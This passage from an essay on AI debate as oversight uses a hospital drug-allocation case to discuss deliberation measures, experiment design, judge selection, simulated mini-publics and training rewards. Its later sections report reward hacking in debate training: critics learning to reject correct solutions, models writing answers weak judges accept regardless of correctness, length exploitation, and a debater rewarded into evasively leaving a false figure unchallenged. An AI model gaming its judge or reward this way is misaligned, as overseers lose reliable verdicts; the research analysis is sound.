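A developer could object that most of this evidence is about representing the public or working towards a shared understanding, and a debate judge doesn't need to do either. Alice and Bob are supposed to supply the opposing views, and the judge has to notice when an argument fails. A model might do this well even if it would make a poor member of a citizens' assembly. The experiments with checkable answers support this distinction, since some weak model judges caught errors after a critic pointed them out, without needing a range of moral views.

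This is a good reply when the debate is about facts or logic. If Bob contradicts himself about the survival scores, one competent judge can see it. But once those errors are gone, someone still has to weigh the extra lives saved against an equal chance for everyone. A panel of similar models will tend to weigh them the same way, and a good debate may not change that, because it can make judges aware of other people's priorities without making them share those priorities. Training would then teach the debaters to appeal to the panel's weighting.

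The developer could vet a model judge without asking it to deliberate, by testing whether its answers to related questions are consistent. Anthropic did this in 2026 with ACCoRD, a set of nearly 14,000 consistency tests for conceptual questions. Models wrote the tests, and the researchers checked and approved 567, which they use to calculate an overall score. For the hospital, a test might check whether a judge that prefers the lottery to the ranking, and the ranking to treating the sickest first, also prefers the lottery to treating the sickest first. If a judge fails many of these tests, the overseer has a reason not to trust its reasoning, but a judge that passes could still be prejudiced in a consistent way.

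Flechtner tested models from 2025 without any special training, and their successors may well do better. Flechtner suggests rewarding models in training when their considerations and preferences fit together across several perspectives. But newer models have not reliably done better so far. Kreia Umbelino and Veri found no clear improvement with size, recency or reasoning ability. In the Korean surveys, GPT-6 Sol was no closer to public opinion than the much older GPT-4.1 mini, although the researchers had switched reasoning off. However, both studies measured how closely models' answers fit with people's, and a model could become much better at judging arguments about the lottery without getting better at predicting what Koreans think about parental leave.

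## How could these measures be used in an oversight protocol?

An overseer could use deliberation measures to test a debate format before relying on it, to decide which verdicts people should check, or to reward debaters during training. A score can suit one of these purposes and not another. For example, a noisy discourse score may be good enough to compare two formats but not to decide whether a person should check a particular verdict. A score that works for testing may also stop working once debaters are trained to raise it.

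### Testing a format on the hospital question

Before letting Alice and Bob advise on who gets the drug, the hospital could test whether their debate helps people judge the question. Nobody has run the experiment proposed below, which combines parts of published studies with a few additions.

Researchers recruit 1,920 people, who rate statements about the case and rank the five policies, as in any DRI survey. The researchers form 160 panels of twelve, with half of each panel leaning towards a lottery and half towards a ranking. They then randomly assign forty panels to each of four conditions:

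- **Debate:** members read a debate between Alice and Bob.
- **Consultancy:** members question one AI that argues for a single policy.
- **Balanced briefing:** members read the same facts and the main considerations on both sides, but nobody argues for a policy or answers anyone.
- **No argument:** members read something unrelated.

Everyone works alone, gives a verdict, repeats the survey straight afterwards and takes it a third time six weeks later.

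The briefing addresses a problem that Baccaro and colleagues point out in deliberative polls. These polls combine information, expert questioning and discussion in one package, so researchers struggle to tell which part changed people's minds. In this experiment, the value of the arguing itself is

(change in DRI after the debate) − (change in DRI after the briefing).

Suppose the DRI rises by 0.15 with Alice and Bob's debate, 0.12 with the briefing and 0.03 with no argument. The debate looks useful compared with no argument, but it adds only 0.03 to what people gain by reading the facts in the briefing.

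The experiment could easily miss a difference that small. By a common rule of thumb, researchers need about

*n* = 16*σ*²/*δ*²

panels per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the changes across panels. If *σ* is 0.15, which is a guess that a pilot study would have to check, 36 panels per condition are enough to detect a difference of 0.1, roughly the average gain in citizens' forums. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take 400 panels per condition. The hospital could therefore find out fairly cheaply whether debate is better than nothing, but it would need a huge study to show that debate is slightly better than a briefing.

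The debate comes in eight versions, which differ in which model defends the lottery, which debater speaks last and which names appear in the patients' files. Five panels read each version. Even when both debaters write at the same time, one speech has to come first on the page, so in their 2026 experiments Carro and colleagues made a second copy of every debate with the order of the arguments swapped.

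A fact-checker compares the debaters' claims with the hospital's records, and a short quiz shows which false claims the judges believed. The researchers correct these mistakes only after the final survey, because otherwise that survey would partly measure the effect of the corrections. They then ask the judges for the verdict again, to see whether the mistakes had affected it.

| Part of the experiment | Where it comes from |
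|---|---|
| Recording beliefs before and after; balancing starting views; one debate per person | Carro and colleagues |
| Showing the arguments in both orders | Carro and colleagues |
| Comparing debate with consultancy | Michael and colleagues |
| Surveying considerations and preferences | Niemeyer and colleagues |
| A group that takes the survey without deliberating | the Uppsala study |
| Varying the names | Irving and Askell, adapting an experiment with résumés |
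| The briefing condition, the six-week survey and the final correction of mistakes | additions to the published debate designs |
| Using the DRI to test AI debate, combining all these parts, and the interpretations in the next table | new and untested |

The hospital should repeat the experiment after training has made Alice and Bob more persuasive. Irving and Askell stress that the real question is how judges cope with debaters who are good at winning, since a judge who sees through a clumsy misleading argument may still fall for a practised one. Comparing the two runs would also show whether Alice and Bob's discourse scores had changed, which a single run can't do because the judges make no speeches.

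### What different results would mean

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Opinions move more than with the briefing, but the DRI does not rise more | The debate persuaded people. There is no evidence that it improved their reasoning. |
| The DRI rises, but verdicts flip with the speaking order | People connected their reasons and choices better, but the order partly decided which choice they made. The hospital should change the format and test it again. |
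| The DRI rises as much with the briefing as with the debate | People needed information. The hospital can give them the briefing. |
| Factual mistakes fall, but nothing else changes | Debate is useful for the factual parts of the question. |
| Discourse scores rise after training, but nothing else changes | The debaters have learned to write better-looking arguments, which did not help the judges. |
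| Discourse scores, the DRI, factual accuracy and the name and order tests all improve, beat the briefing where the two can be compared, and the judges' gains last six weeks | Debate improved people's judgement in these respects. This still does not show that the lottery or the ranking is right. |

The DRI can rise even when speaking order decides the verdict. Suppose everyone on one panel hears Bob last, comes to give equal chances more weight, and prefers the lottery. Everyone on another panel hears Alice last, comes to give saving lives more weight, and prefers the ranking. Within each panel, people's choices fit their considerations, so both panels get a high DRI, and the effect of speaking order shows only when the panels are compared.

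An unchanged DRI is also ambiguous. If a panel's choices already fitted its considerations before the debate, its DRI has little room to rise, and members may still have changed their minds for a good reason, such as learning the correct survival rates. The fact quiz would help to show whether they had learned such facts.

*The Deliberative Deficit* calls good discourse without a gain in the DRI "form without substance". A gain in the DRI can also mislead if the panel's members were alike from the start. Choosing members with a balance of views on the lottery only partly guards against this, because twelve people can disagree about the lottery and still all overlook the hospital's promises to its long-standing patients.

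The results would be more useful for choosing between formats than for certifying one. Irving and Askell expect a finding such as "structure A is reliably better than structure B" to carry over to more advanced AI systems better than an estimate of how well A works. The same seems true of the DRI, because its absolute level depends so much on the survey.

### Finding and training good judges

The experiment could also help the hospital choose judges. Irving and Askell hope researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges", by analogy with the superforecasters in psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The superforecasters were amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. They did even better in teams, and brief training in probability improved ordinary people's forecasts for a year or two.

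The analogy is imperfect because forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. Irving and Askell suggest identifying good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, experts or people who had more time to think. They would prefer a method that needs no independent source of truth, but they accept that researchers need one to test whether the method works. On the lottery question, a judge might agree with other judges only because they share the same values.

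A safer filter would exclude judges only for mistakes that supporters of both policies recognise. The hospital could drop judges who often believe false survival figures or whose verdicts change with a patient's name. It should not drop judges for a low individual DRI, since Eve might score badly only because the survey omits the special duty she cares about. Irving and Askell warn that any filter could bias the choice of judges, so the hospital should also check whether the remaining judges hold the same mix of views as the original group.

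Training judges raises a similar difficulty. Irving and Askell suggest practice, peer review, teaching people about their biases, and argument mapping, which means drawing a diagram of how claims support each other. Any of these might help Carol notice that Bob has not answered a point. But a trainer who illustrates bad reasoning only with arguments for the lottery will produce judges who distrust the lottery. The hospital could check for this by comparing trained and untrained judges' verdicts on debates that contain no factual errors.

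A panel of judges is not a substitute for good individual judges. Voting added little in the three-person panels of Carro and colleagues, and in *SLMJury*, discussion among small model judges never produced higher accuracy than the best member achieved alone. On a value question, a panel is probably more useful for revealing a disagreement than for settling it by vote.

### Checking a verdict and knowing when to defer

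Once a format is in use, an overseer has to decide which verdicts people should review. A simple test is to repeat the debate once with the speaking order reversed and see whether the verdict changes. But if a model judge picks the lottery with probability *p* regardless of order, two runs will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 48% when *p* is 0.6 and about 10% when *p* is 0.95. A single changed verdict may therefore mean only that *p* is close to 0.5.

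Repeating the debate more often can distinguish a close question from an order effect. If the judge picks the lottery in nine of ten debates when Bob speaks last and in two of ten when Alice does, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the hospital should not use the verdict. If the judge picks it in six of ten either way, the order probably matters little, but the verdicts are too inconsistent for the hospital to rely on. In both cases, a person should review the question.

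That person may not be able to answer it either. Irving and Askell call giving up "our most powerful intervention". They mean recognising that people can't reliably answer some kinds of question and preventing AI systems from pretending to answer them reliably. Developers could train a model to estimate its own uncertainty, or train judges to notice when a question is beyond them. Irving and Askell also let a judge declare a tie, which matters in training because forcing a choice rewards one debater even when neither deserved to win.

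The DRI could help the hospital decide what to do after a system defers. If a panel still disagrees about the lottery and has a low DRI, its members may not yet understand what divides them, and further discussion could help. If the DRI is high, they probably disagree because they weigh lives and equal chances differently. Another debate is unlikely to settle that, and the hospital should turn to whoever has the authority to decide, or hold a vote. Nobody has tested the DRI for this purpose, and a survey that left out an important consideration could mislead the hospital in either case.

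Even when patients are dying, the AI system can decline to choose without stopping treatment. The hospital would follow its existing rule, or a temporary compromise such as drawing lots among patients with similar chances, while its staff and patients discuss a permanent policy. Irving and Askell point out that inaction by an AI system leaves people where they would have been without a powerful one. If the existing rule treats poorer patients unfairly, however, deferring prolongs the unfairness.

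### Leike's simulated mini-publics

People can't review every doubtful verdict if AI systems make millions of them. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, suggested a way round this in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). A real mini-public can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so Leike proposed training a language model to imitate one:

1. Developers collect value questions that a chatbot has to deal with, such as borderline cases in its content policy.
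2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on some of these questions, with AI assistants to help them find and understand the facts. The developers record everything.
3. The developers train a model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about the person's upbringing, politics, moral convictions and formative experiences.
4. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and a rule combines their conclusions into an answer.

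Leike imagined a button in ChatGPT for objecting to an answer. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public, whose discussion the user could read or join. If the simulated group disagreed with the answer, people could review the case, and developers could use it in training. Leike wanted the simulation to be a cheap approximation to democratic decisions and said people should always be involved in important ones. Under his proposal, the hospital could use a simulated panel to pick out doubtful verdicts, but a group of real people should decide the policy.

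Leike considered three ways to measure whether a model's imitation of mini-public participants works. The first is to test how well the model predicts participants' exact words, but this puts too much weight on phrasing. The second is to ask participants to rate how well the model represents them, which shows whether they feel represented. The third is to check whether simulated mini-publics reach the same decisions as real ones. Leike thought this was the best measure, but it is also the most expensive.

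Comparing the two panels' decisions is still an incomplete test. A simulated panel could choose the lottery because its members defer to one another, while the real panel chose it after learning how unreliable the survival scores are. Giving both panels the DRI survey before and after they deliberate would show whether they changed in similar ways. This seems worth adding to Leike's proposal, particularly because the simulated Koreans in the study by Jang and colleagues represented real opinion so poorly. That study did not test the proposal directly, though, because its models worked from short profiles and had not learned from recordings of the people they imitated.

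Leike listed many drawbacks himself. Models may reproduce stereotypes, and simulating people who change their minds as they learn is technically hard. A democratic process can also make a bad decision, and if a simulated one does, there is nobody to hold responsible. The outcome depends heavily on how the system combines opinions. Ordinary voting tends to override minorities that care strongly about an issue, so Leike considered quadratic voting, in which people can buy extra votes on an issue at a rising price. He suggested rerunning the simulation with different members and voting rules to see whether the answer changes.

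Another problem is how to make simulated people better at deliberating without changing their values. Leike notes that people's values tend to change as they become more educated and learn to think critically. A model of Dan that understands survival statistics perfectly may express different preferences from Dan's. It is unclear whether the model would then be wrong about Dan or a better guide to what he would want on reflection. This is the problem of reflective equilibrium, and simulating a mini-public doesn't solve it.

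### When a score becomes a reward

The most ambitious use of these measures would be to reward debaters for good deliberation as well as for winning. Suppose a debater's reward is

*R* = *V* + *λD*,

where *V* is the share of the judge's votes it wins, *D* is its discourse score on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets how much the discourse score matters. Bob can bluntly expose a false survival figure, which wins 60% of the votes and scores 0.4 for discourse. Or he can thank Alice for her important point, give two polished justifications and leave the figure alone, which wins 50% of the votes and scores 0.9. With any *λ* above 0.2, the polite evasion earns more. Training will then teach Bob to leave the false figure alone, although nobody intended this.

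The DRI is no safer as a reward, because debaters could raise it by leading every judge to the same view, including a mistaken one.

No published study appears to have trained debaters on either measure. The closest evidence comes from training on a judge's verdicts about mathematics, where an answer key shows what happened. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash learned from the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They measured how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

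MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)],

where *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Suppose a judge sees 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and accepts 40 of the right and 20 of the wrong. The MCC is 0.41. If training then leads the judge to accept 45 of the right and 40 of the wrong, the MCC falls to 0.14, even though the share of answers it accepts, and so the reward, has risen from 60% to 85%.

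The model that trained without a critic learned to write solutions that the judge accepted whether or not they were correct, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy also peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the higher peak is, because they treat repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

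The more stable accuracy is the more important result for value questions. A developer with an answer key can stop training when accuracy peaks. The hospital has no answer key and couldn't tell when that happens, so it needs a method whose accuracy doesn't fall afterwards. Kenton and colleagues caution, however, that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments when a question has no objective answer.

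Debate did not automatically protect the judge from being exploited. In early runs, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by capping criticisms at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run, and they think the critic would probably exploit the judge by default without some such limit. The cap also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. A critic of the hospital's ranking might need more than 150 words to explain how chronic illness affects the survival scores.

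Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it got more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, so it later almost stopped confirming correct ones. If debaters gain by being unfair to each other, asking them to be respectful will probably not work either.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The proposer's accuracy improved, and by more than it did with consultancy. But the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, because the critic learned to criticize correct solutions as wrong and the judge increasingly accepted these criticisms. These results come from a single training run per method, and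 the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts.

The proposer's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because a correct solution may still have the best chance of being accepted even when the judge rejects most solutions. In mathematics, a developer might tolerate this, since users see only the proposer's answer. On the lottery question, the hospital could see that the judge had begun to reject nearly every proposal, but it couldn't check whether the proposals were getting better.

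Wells and colleagues blame their format for rewarding the critic for every rejection, fair or not, and for letting it speak last. They suggest penalising criticisms that the proposer can show to be spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the format robust or whether debaters would keep finding new weaknesses.

More rounds of debate may help. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, letting the proposer reply to the critic made verdicts more reliable. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected the drafts the judge liked best and found that longer debates were harder to exploit. They also found that improving the critic along with the proposer added little, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped only when the two trained together.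 One possible reason for the difference is that selecting drafts can only find behaviour the model already produces occasionally, while training can create new behaviour.

Kenton and colleagues also tried something close to rewarding good form. They asked the model to set out its solutions in short numbered steps, which should have made them easier to judge, and penalised it for breaking the format. Its accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell faster. They suspect the model put effort into the format that it could have put into the mathematics. A debater rewarded for complete justifications and polite replies may face the same trade-off.

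These results are a reason to keep deliberation measures out of the reward and use them only as checks. But a developer who trains twenty versions of a debater and releases the one with the best DRI result is still selecting for the score, only more slowly. Checking with another model may not help either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained on the verdicts of reasoning judges learned to write misleading outputs that a stronger judge also rated highly and that scored well on a common benchmark. The hospital would do better to use fresh panels of people, new survey statements and tests that the developers have not seen.

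### Who chooses the measure?

Choosing a measure is itself a value choice. An overseer who uses the DRI assumes that people's choices should fit their stated considerations in a way that others share, and one who uses the content scores of the DQI ranks appeals to the common good above appeals to special duties. A developer could settle part of the lottery question by choosing a measure, without arguing for the lottery.

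Asking the public only moves this problem. Anthropic acknowledged the "outsized role" its developers play in selecting a model's values, and trained a model on principles drawn from members of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes the project, says that it involved several subjective decisions and that people can reasonably dispute what "a public's preferences" means. Treating mini-publics as the standard is also a choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls random selection and deliberation the dominant approach in research on AI and democracy, and argues that it has limitations.

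Deliberation measures differ in how much they assume, so it goes too far to dismiss them all as the developer's values disguised as science. Nearly everyone can accept that a verdict should not rest on a false survival figure or a patient's name, whatever they think of lotteries. People can more reasonably reject the DRI, because someone may have good reasons that don't fit how anyone else sees the issue.

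The hospital could therefore ask supporters of both policies to agree on the tests before anyone sees the results, and then check whether its conclusion depends on which test it uses. If debate does better than the briefing on every agreed test, the choice of test hardly matters. If debate reduces factual mistakes but makes verdicts depend more on who speaks last, the hospital has to decide which effect matters more, and the patients should have a say.
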